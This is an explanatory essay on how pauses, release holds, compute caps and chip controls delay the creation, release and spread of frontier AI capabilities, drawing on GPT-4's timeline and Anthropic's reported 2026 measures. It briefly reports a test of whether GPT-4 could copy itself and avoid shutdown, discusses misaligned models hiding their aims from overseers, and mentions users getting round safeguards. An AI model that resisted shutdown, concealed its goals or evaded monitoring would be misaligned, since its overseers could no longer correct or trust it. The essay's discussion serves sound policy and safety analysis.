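# Delaying AI Training, Release and Spread: Which Delay Reduces Which Risk

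## How a frontier model gets from a training plan to general use

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models, and products like ChatGPT run on them. People who want to slow AI down, whether they fear accidents, criminal use or mass unemployment, are mostly concerned with frontier models. Their proposals apply at different stages. A government might stop a company from training a model. A company might train one but not release it, or sell access to it while trying to keep rivals from copying it.

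Most models go through the same stages in roughly the same order. The developer trains the model, first with pretraining and then with reinforcement learning, and tests it. Staff start using it in-house. A few chosen outsiders get access, then the public. Other developers produce models that are as good, and over a longer period firms, schools and households work the technology into what they do. The stages overlap, and some testing continues throughout, but the order is stable enough to assign dates to the stages.

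### Training

Frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training means adjusting the weights repeatedly until the network's outputs come close to what the developer wants. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it.

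Compute, or computing power, refers to both the specialised chips and the amount of calculation they do. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in a training run as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's training of a model with 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for that model, matching the figure from the research organisation Epoch AI. Few organisations can pay for this. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts.

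Traditionally, pretraining uses most of the computation needed to train a model. The developer collects text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and filters out duplicates and unwanted material. The network then receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The training software compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one. This process repeats for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is awkward to use. When OpenAI gave outside experts the base version of GPT-4 to probe for dangers, they had trouble getting useful output from it.

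Developers use reinforcement learning to make the model useful. They have it produce outputs, then adjust its weights by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied that model, describes one common form. People first write example answers, and the model is trained to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's own answers, and a second model is trained to predict those rankings. The developer trains the first model further, using the second model's predictions as the reward. Where a computer can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, the developer can skip the human rankings and reward correct answers directly.

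The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since early 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from letting models do more calculation before they answer, rather than from making them bigger. Reinforcement learning, which is part of this later training, therefore no longer looks like finishing work on a model whose abilities are already fixed. A model can gain important abilities months after pretraining ends, which makes the date on which it was "trained" less definite.

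### From the laboratory to the public

Developers usually alternate between rounds of reinforcement learning and rounds of testing until they are satisfied with the results. Some tests are standard exams in mathematics, coding or science. Others are adversarial tests, called red teaming, in which people try to make the model give dangerous advice or check whether it could carry out an attack by itself. Developers also build a system around the model, with a chat window, web access, filters that block harmful requests, and software that lets the model carry out a task in many steps. ChatGPT is such a system, and GPT-4 was one of the models inside it.

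Internal use can begin while much of this is still going on. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and think some may never be released. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do part of their work is very valuable to its owner even before it has customers. In 2024, Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI.

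Outsiders see little of this stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system externally. Internal use also produces few of the public signals that would prompt anyone to look. Regulators may be able to apply the law more widely than they have so far. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and concluded that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release.

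A model's release can be limited or general. In a limited release, the developer gives access to outside users it chooses, such as safety testers or selected customers. In a general release, any paying or registered user can use the model, through a website or through an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to it. In both cases the weights normally stay on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, tighten the filters or switch the model off.

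In an open-weight release, the developer gives up that control by publishing the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Once copies are out, nobody can recall them. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid military and other harmful uses, but, as Time reported in 2024, such terms are hard to enforce after the download, and Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an old Llama model.

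Meanwhile, other developers catch up. Some train a comparable model themselves, which gets cheaper over time because of algorithmic efficiency, meaning that better methods get the same capability from less compute. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a cheaper way to catch up. Google made its small Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in this way. Distillation appeals to companies with little compute, and the differences in compute between companies are large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

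Everyday adoption is probably the slowest stage. Even after anyone can buy a model, hospitals, law firms and tax offices must adopt it, and their staff must change how they work before it makes much difference. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, told Time that fully integrating these systems would likely take years even if AI progress stopped.

### GPT-4 from August 2022 to July 2024

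GPT-4 is a useful example of these stages because OpenAI published some of the dates and later models have since overtaken it. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, in fields from chemistry to law. They worked with early versions of the model, so this was a limited release, though a very small one. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers, gather resources and avoid shutdown, and found that it mostly could not.

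OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 while the experts tested it. It trained the model to refuse certain requests, retrained it using the testers' findings, and set up monitoring. On 10 March 2023 it ran adversarial tests on the version it planned to launch. Epoch AI lists the release date as 14 March, about seven months after training ended. OpenAI says it spent six months making the model "safer and more aligned", and notes in a footnote to the system card that some of the safety work began on unfinished versions. The two figures measure slightly different things, but either is a reasonable rough length for this stage.

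The Alignment Research Center tested an earlier version of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI released. The released version could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both improvements are relevant to the abilities the group had been looking for. So GPT-4 existed in some form in August, seven months before the public could use it, but the gap was shorter for some of its abilities. The published dates do not show how much shorter.

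An open-weight model caught up with GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Time. Epoch's later capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, agrees reasonably well. It gives Llama 128 in Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, and a separate edition gives the March 2023 GPT-4 about 126, with an uncertainty range of 121.5 to 134. The gap is about 23 months if counted from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, but Meta also had its own model in-house for some time before releasing it.

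Using a different benchmark changes the date again. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI measured 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 51% for Llama 3.1 405B. That gap is large enough that another open-weight model had probably matched GPT-4 earlier. DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, scored 42% and came out in May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1 405B.

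The compute figures for these models show the effect of algorithmic efficiency. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly twice the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, so Meta could have matched GPT-4 largely by using more compute. DeepSeek-V2 took about a twentieth of the GPT-4 estimate. That estimate is rough because little information is public, but even the bottom of Epoch's range is eight times what DeepSeek used. Results on one examination are weak evidence that two models are equally capable in general, but they are decent evidence that a rival can reproduce at least some of what a frontier model can do with far less compute than the original took.

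These lags have since shortened. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Even the longer estimate in *How far behind are open models?* is eight to ten months, on tests whose questions are not public.

### Three risks, and a question about dates

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Stix and colleagues worry most about a system that hides such aims from the people in charge of it while they use it to build its successors.

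Misuse means people use a system to do harm, for example to write malware or plan a biological attack. The system may be doing exactly what its user asks, so the danger depends heavily on who has access and how well the safeguards work.

Disruption here means change that happens faster than society can adjust. The usual example is workers losing jobs faster than they can find or train for new ones. Disruption can happen even if every system works properly and every user is honest. OpenAI expected GPT-4 and its successors to affect, over time, even work that has historically required years of education, such as legal services.

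Delay might help with any of these, and OpenAI considered delaying GPT-4 further. Before the launch, it asked forecasters how the timing and publicity of the release would affect "acceleration risk", its term for a race between developers that lowers safety standards and brings advanced AI sooner. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk. The public would then have got GPT-4 in September 2023 instead of March, but the model would still have existed since August 2022, and OpenAI's staff could have kept using it throughout. It is hard to say whether Meta would have reached the same level any later than it did. The phrase "delays AI by six months" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to any of these dates.

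## Creation, release and spread as three separate dates

A claim about delay has to specify a capability as well as a date, because AI in general has no arrival date. One hypothetical capability that is specific enough to date, at least in principle, is breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, in at least half of attempts, for under $10,000 of computing.

The creation date is the first day a model with this ability exists at any developer. The general release date is the first day any paying or registered user can use such a model, whoever made it. The spread date is the first day many independent actors have the ability in a form that no single company can switch off. Ordinary customers don't count towards the spread date, because a company can cut off their access. The spread date means little until someone states which actors and how many, since five rich developers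 might have the ability years before fifty criminal gangs do.

Internal use and any limited release happen between creation and general release. This period lasted about seven months for the abilities GPT-4 already had when OpenAI finished training it.

A measure's delay is how much later something happens with the measure in place than it would have happened without it. This can differ from the length of a pause. If a developer stops work for six months, but a late delivery of chips would have held it up for four of those months anyway, the pause delays its model by two months. The length of a pause is easy to measure, but the delay always has to be estimated, because only one of the two dates being compared can be observed.

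### How the dates depend on each other

Several developers may be heading for the same capability, and the creation date is the earliest of their dates. If developer 1 would get there on date C₁, developer 2 on C₂ and so on, then

C = min(C₁, C₂, C₃, …)

This makes it hard for one company to delay first creation by itself. Suppose company A would reach the level on 1 March and company B on 1 May. If A pauses for six months, it arrives on 1 September, but B still arrives on 1 May, so first creation is delayed by only two months. If B had been ahead, A's pause would not have delayed first creation at all. If the other developers' dates don't change, a company's pause can delay first creation by at most its lead over the next company. But B may have been learning from A's products, in which case A's pause would delay B too, and A may make up some of the lost time after it resumes.

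General release follows the same rule, since it happens as soon as any developer makes a sufficiently capable model available to the public. A developer must have such a model before it can release it.

Spread happens by whichever route is quickest. An actor can train a comparable model independently, imitate an available one (by distillation, for instance), download open weights, or steal weights. Hence

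S = min(independent training, imitation, open weights, theft)

where each entry is the date on which enough of the chosen actors would have the capability by that route alone. For a single actor the formula is exact. For a group it gives the latest possible date, because some members may steal what others train for themselves.

These routes open at different times. Theft is possible from the day the model is created. Imitation needs the model's outputs, so it normally starts with release, though a limited release may be enough. The open-weights route opens only if somebody decides to publish the weights. A developer can have the chips, people and methods needed for independent training without seeing the leader's model, although knowing that such a model is possible probably helps.

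Delaying a model's creation therefore tends to delay its release and spread too. If OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 two months later and then tested it for as long as it did, the public would have got it two months later. But a developer that has fallen behind schedule may shorten its testing, so that release is delayed by less than creation. Spread is not delayed at all if the quickest route to it was through another developer.

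Delaying a model's release does not change when it is created, and it does not hold back thieves or independent developers. Only those who imitate the released model have to wait, so the delay postpones spread only if imitation would have been the quickest route. Some measures affect a single route. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mentions a possible rule requiring developers to wait several months before distributing a frontier model's weights. Such a rule would delay that model's spread through open weights without affecting paid access to it.

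### Two feedbacks on the next model

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed capability level. But what a company does with one model also affects when it will have the next, more capable one, through the revenue it earns from the model and how it uses the model internally.

A released model earns money, and the developer spends some of it on training a successor. Withholding a model should therefore delay its successor, especially if the developer is short of money. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was not short of money in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which examines the prospectus for the company's public share sale, that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion at the end of June. The share sale in November brought in about $81 billion more. Anthropic could probably go without several months of sales from one model and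 still pay for its next training run. Over a longer period, withholding models is more likely to delay their successors, because Anthropic will need products to sell to meet its commitments to buy computing, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

Feedback from internal use is faster and needs no customers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn of 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. The estimate is rough. Tech Trenches, a newsletter highly critical of Anthropic, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that Anthropic redacted most of the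 evidence METR had found most informative. Still, Anthropic itself acknowledged in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

In late 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and kept it in-house. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Anthropic reportedly used Opus to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which customers could buy, and to help judge Sonnet's outputs. If the report is right, Opus never had a general release date, but some of its capabilities reached the public through Sonnet. That is a good reason to attach release dates to capabilities rather than to named products.

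### Hard cases

A model can become more capable after training ends. Suppose a developer finishes a model's weights in January, and the model cannot break into the well-defended network. In April, engineers give it better tools and let it do more computing before it answers, and it succeeds. The creation date for this ability is in April, because no system had it before then. The January date still matters for theft, because anyone who stole the weights in February would need only the April improvements to gain the ability. If the developer had published the weights in January, the ability might spread within days of its creation, once the engineers described their method.

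The creation date also depends on cost. Extra computing at answer time is expensive, so the break-in may first be possible at $1 million an attempt and only later at $10,000. These are two capability levels with separate creation dates, and anyone making a claim about delay should say which level they mean.

The date of a pretraining run does not determine when a capability will exist. GPT-5 was stronger than its predecessor but used less pretraining compute, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A company that postpones its next pretraining run can still improve its existing models.

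If someone steals a model's weights, the creation and general release dates stay the same, but the model has spread to the thieves, and to anyone they share it with, from the day they get it running. That day may come before general release, so the three dates do not always fall in the usual order. If the theft goes unnoticed, everyone's estimate of the spread date will be too late. A break-in to the service itself is a milder case, because the intruders have the model only until the company locks them out. This is closer to an unintended limited release than to spread. Tech Trenches says an unauthorised group got access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day in April 2026 when the company announced it and called it too dangerous for the public.

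If a model has working safeguards against dangerous requests, general release has a different date for each ability. The public can use the model for ordinary programming from launch day, but can use it to attack networks only once the developer lifts the safeguards or users find a dependable way round them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point about misuse in a passage quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. He wrote that whether people can use a system for a cyberattack "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them". Rivals can still begin imitating the model on launch day. A rival that distils its answers to harmless programming questions may end up with much of the underlying skill and few of the refusals.

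Withholding a model in one country delays the date on which people there can lawfully use it, but not the general release date as defined here, because users elsewhere can still register. For workers in that country who fear losing their jobs, the local date may be the one that matters. It matters much less for hacking and imitation, because attackers abroad can still reach the country's networks and rivals can imitate the model from wherever it is on sale. If the country is a large enough market, however, the developer may postpone the launch everywhere, in which case the local rule also delays general release.

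### Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Part 1, published in September, had asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. In Part 2 he repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but he described several steps Anthropic was taking to slow itself and proposed a law. He presented the steps as experiments and made no permanent commitment, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Most headlines mentioned only a delay to the next model, but these measures affect different dates.

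Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a wait of six weeks or more, and Amodei said it would wait longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory by then. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company is using the time to improve alignment, meaning how reliably its models behave as intended, and to protect their weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to the summary of his notes to the essay in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in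 AI Development* (2026).

This step directly delays only Anthropic's own creation of a capability. It delays the first creation by any developer only if Anthropic would have got there first, and then by no more than Anthropic's lead. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Those gaps are a fair reason to think Anthropic could lose its position, but a weaker reason to think the capability would first be created six weeks later. If Anthropic leads by one month, first creation is delayed by one month, and if another company is already ahead, it may not be delayed at all.

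The restricted clusters may have a larger effect on the spread date. If a thief would otherwise have stolen the new model's weights soon after training, preventing the theft could delay spread by far more than six weeks, until others gained the same capability by a slower route. Nobody knows whether such a theft would have happened, so nobody can estimate the delay.

Anthropic was also holding back finished models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carries a CNN report, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Tech Trenches describes a narrower hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The narrower version fits better with Anthropic's launches that month, which included Fable 5.2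 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In both accounts, the hold delays general release but not creation. It may also have delayed internal use, because the CNN report quotes Amodei writing of "costly delays" to internal as well as commercial launches. Neither account gives an end date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period begins after it trains a model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, the company will not use the model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Once the company has cleared the model for internal use, staff may use it for safety and security research during those days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait does not change the model's creation date, because the model already exists, and it need not delay release if testing would have taken two weeks anyway. It delays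 the creation of the successor, because the new model cannot help develop it during the wait. That delay is probably shorter than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with older models.

Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. He wants a law requiring a longer wait. Frontier companies would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, again with an exemption for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This too would delay the successor's creation. But it would apply to all the American frontier companies, so one of them could not take the lead simply because another was waiting.

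An American law would presumably not cover Chinese developers. If they really are six to twelve months behind, and their own dates do not change, the law could delay first creation worldwide by at most roughly that long, however many generations of models it covered. Their dates might well slip too, to the extent that they depend on imitating American models.

Other parts of the proposed law could affect different dates. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable, and the date affected would depend on which they blocked. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, but according to Diario TI he proposes no values for them. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Tech Trenches points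 out that they gave no numerical threshold or timeline, and without those it is impossible to say which date their limits would move.

### The dispute over verification

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic is the only source for the plan and the change to it, and it alone decides when its security is good enough to go ahead. The newsletter similarly objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities research and safety research for the 14 days. Amodei wrote that an outside evaluator could judge where that line falls, but did not say that anyone would check which jobs had used the new model. The newsletter quotes his remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

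The best evidence that something did change comes from the prospectus Anthropic made public on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. In it, Anthropic said that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier base model. Its stated reason, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, was to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property. It warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A company takes a legal risk if it makes a false statement in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic changed something. Tech Trenches objects that the company described the delay to investors as a business risk and then, once the shares were trading, described it to everyone else as safety leadership.

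Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month", but did not give an exact length. According to the November account, the run had not begun, so Anthropic postponed its start, although NDTV reported a pause in training. "More than a month" is consistent with "at least six weeks", but the public descriptions also allow a much longer delay. A postponement from November to January could last up to thirteen weeks, from 1 November to 31 January, which could be twice as long as the figure in the headlines.

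Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would do the rest of its "pacing" only if the whole industry did. That reading does not fit easily with a postponement the company had already made alone, unless it considered the postponement security work rather than pacing.

Evaluators with enough access could resolve part of the dispute. METR's researchers were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and evaluators in that position could in principle inspect the planning documents and, later, the records of which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. In his review of the November essay, Mowshowitz doubts that the companies are giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

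Even a confirmed plan would only be evidence of when pretraining would otherwise have begun, because AI schedules slip for ordinary reasons. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the release timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped, when leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their large training runs. If technical trouble would have pushed the November start back to mid-December anyway, and pretraining begins in early January, Anthropic's decision will have delayed it by about three weeks.

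## What a training pause does to the date a capability first exists

Anthropic's postponed pretraining run was one company's pause on one stage of training. There are other ways to delay the creation of a capability. Many companies can pause together, a law can cap the computing power used in any one training run, export rules can keep chips from some developers, and a company can promise not to pass a certain capability level until it has specific safeguards. In all these cases, the length of the restriction is a poor guide to the length of the delay, usually because developers make up time afterwards or because someone else creates the capability first.

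### Pauses, compute caps and chip controls

A pause stops some or all training for a fixed time, or until developers meet some condition. A cap on training compute forbids only runs above a given size. A cap of 10²⁶ operations, for example, would permit runs up to about two and a half times as large as the one that produced Llama 3.1 405B.

A fixed cap on training compute restricts developers less as methods improve. Suppose a capability would take 9 × 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, and without the cap a developer would do that run in six months. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the run needs only 10²⁶ operations after two years. If that is within the cap, the cap has delayed the capability by 18 months. The real delay might be longer. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis of whether limits on training lead to faster progress later,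 some better methods become possible or worthwhile only at larger scale, so a cap would also slow the search for them. Enforcement also gets harder over time, because more organisations can afford a run above the limit.

Chip controls restrict who can buy or make the most advanced chips. The United States has limited exports of these chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Developers train and run models on much the same chips, so a shortage affects both. Transformer cites an estimate that running models took up 44% of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A developer with too few chips has to take compute for training from its customers or its own researchers, who also need to run models. A chip shortage in China delays the first creation of a capability only if a Chinese developer would otherwise have created it first. If not, the shortage mainly affects how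 the capability spreads.

### Capability thresholds and perplexity

A pause triggered by a capability threshold has no set length. If a developer would reach the threshold on date X and will have the required safeguards ready on date R, the pause delays the capability by R − X, or not at all if the safeguards are ready first. A company that would reach the threshold in March but can't monitor its model well enough until July waits four months. Nobody can know the delay in advance, because it depends on how fast safety research goes. But the pause gives a company that wants to move on a reason to fund that research.

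If several developers are to stop at the same threshold, they need a common way to measure how close they are. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a developer runs the model on text that it kept out of the training data. For each token, the developer records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

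log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gave a probability of 1/2 to one correct token and 1/8 to the next, its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. It was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because nobody can predict real text perfectly, and nobody knows how far above zero the floor lies.

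OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on its own internal code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for recent models. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4. Pachocki credits the company's first groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76, or a probability of about 47%. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

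Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until people can understand and monitor models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on monitoring, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman gave no figure for the first limit and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

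Choosing the first limit would be hard. Pachocki admits it was not clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which scores. A limit meant to delay a dangerous capability has to come before that capability appears, and developers may learn where the limit should have been only after one of them has passed that point.

Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes models capable. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the published graph as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same. If so, a limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, including its reasoning models. It might have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model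 that was widely considered a disappointment. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this.

Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit has the advantage of not loosening as training methods improve. A developer that finds a more efficient way to pretrain will reach the limit sooner. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and prefers perplexity to compute for roughly this reason.

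Perplexity scores from different developers can be compared, but it is difficult. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These two scores are comparable because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer, while other developers use different tokenizers and test data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

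### How much time a developer makes up

Suppose a developer stops all progress for six months and then resumes. AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens next. In the old-rate model, progress continues from where it stopped at its previous speed, so every later capability arrives six months late. In the catch-up model, progress jumps to where it would have been without the pause once training resumes, so capabilities due during the pause arrive when it ends, and later ones arrive on time.

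AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where. In one middle case, the pause starts at month 0 and lasts six months, and progress then runs at 1.5 times its normal speed. A capability due at month 6 needs six months of normal progress, which now takes four, so it arrives at month 10, four months late. A capability due at month 18 needs 18 months of normal progress, which now takes 12, so it arrives on time.

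| Due without the pause | Arrives, old rate | Arrives, 1.5 times normal speed | Arrives, immediate catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Month 9 (6 late) | Month 8 (5 late) | Month 6 (3 late) |
| Month 6 | Month 12 (6 late) | Month 10 (4 late) | Month 6 (on time) |
| Month 12 | Month 18 (6 late) | Month 14 (2 late) | Month 12 (on time) |
| Month 18 | Month 24 (6 late) | Month 18 (on time) | Month 18 (on time) |

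More generally, if the pause lasts P months and progress afterwards runs at s times normal speed, a capability due at month m arrives at P + m/s. Its delay is

P − m(1 − 1/s)

until this reaches zero. The result is quite sensitive to s. At 1.2 times normal speed, the developer needs until month 36 to catch up after a six-month pause. At twice normal speed it needs only until month 12. Since nobody has a good estimate of s, a claim that a pause delayed AI "by six months" is fairly safe for capabilities that were just about to appear and speculative for anything a year or more away.

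Progress should slow to its normal speed once the developer is back on the old curve, because the developer will have used up the chips and ideas that let it go faster. If progress continued at 1.5 times normal speed, a capability due at month 24 would arrive at month 22. That could happen if, say, fear of falling behind had attracted extra investment during the pause, but catching up alone would not cause it.

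Catch-up after a pause can leave people less time to respond to warnings, even when no capability arrives earlier than it would have without the pause. At 1.5 times normal speed, two capability levels that would have been three months apart are two months apart. If the lower level gives the first clear warning of a danger at the higher one, people have one month less to respond.

### What decides the size of the overhang

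An overhang is unused computing power or ideas that build up during a pause and allow faster progress after it. The main reason to expect a large one is that companies could keep building chips and data centres while training is paused. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a fivefold increase in compute every year would be ambitious but might be feasible. At that rate, the largest training run a company could do would grow about 2.2 times during a six-month pause. The company could then go straight to a run of that size, which its researchers would have had six months to plan.

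AI Impacts gives several reasons to expect a smaller overhang. Developers learn by doing, so a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ the year before. A pause also weakens the feedback loops from revenue and internal use, and makes it harder to attract investors and good researchers. Chips left idle during the pause can be used afterwards, but the computation they could have done in the meantime is lost.

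The effect of a pause depends on what determines a developer's speed. If speed depends only on how good the developer's existing models are, a six-month halt delays every later capability by six months, as in the old-rate model. If it depends on the number of chips in the world, which keeps growing during the halt, the developer can catch up. Pachocki's account suggests that existing models matter more than they used to. He says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and he thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. That should make a complete halt harder to recover from than it would have been in 2023. But a pause that stops only large training runs lets researchers use their best existing models to plan the next run, so AI assistance could enlarge the overhang.

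The harm from an overhang depends on how the limit ends. If the limit is permanent and nobody can evade it, the overhang does no harm, because nobody can use it. A limit is dangerous if it ends suddenly, which could happen if it expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it in alarm at progress abroad. AI Impacts therefore prefers safety audits of training runs, or perhaps a gradually rising cap, to a fixed cap that suddenly ends. It also notes that some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, don't create an overhang. Chip controls are closer to these than a pause is, because a developer that could not buy chips for a year has no stockpile to switch on when the controls end, although the manufacturer might.

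Even a large overhang may be tolerable. In the 1.5-times example, the capability due at month 6 arrives four months later, but there is less time between later capabilities. Whether that is a good trade depends on what people do with the four months, and on whether time is worth more once more dangerous and more useful models exist. AI Impacts suspects that it is, because safety researchers can then study and use powerful models, but it still calls the general claim that slowing AI is bad because of overhang "far too strong". This seems right, at least for short pauses. A six-month pause followed by modest catch-up still delays near-term capabilities by several months, if the pause stops the work that leads to them and no other developer reaches them first.

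### Bottlenecks and rivals

A pause does not delay a training run if the company would have had to wait at least as long for something else. Suppose the next run needs a data centre that opens in June and a training method that researchers would finish in March. A two-month pause in research would delay the method until May, but the run would still start in June. A two-month pause in construction would delay the run until August.

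Shortages like this have been common. You (2025) estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI would have had to use around half its chips for three months. A pause on runs of that size would have delayed its progress little or not at all while it waited for more chips. A pause on reinforcement learning, which needed fewer chips and was improving models quickly, might have delayed its progress much more.

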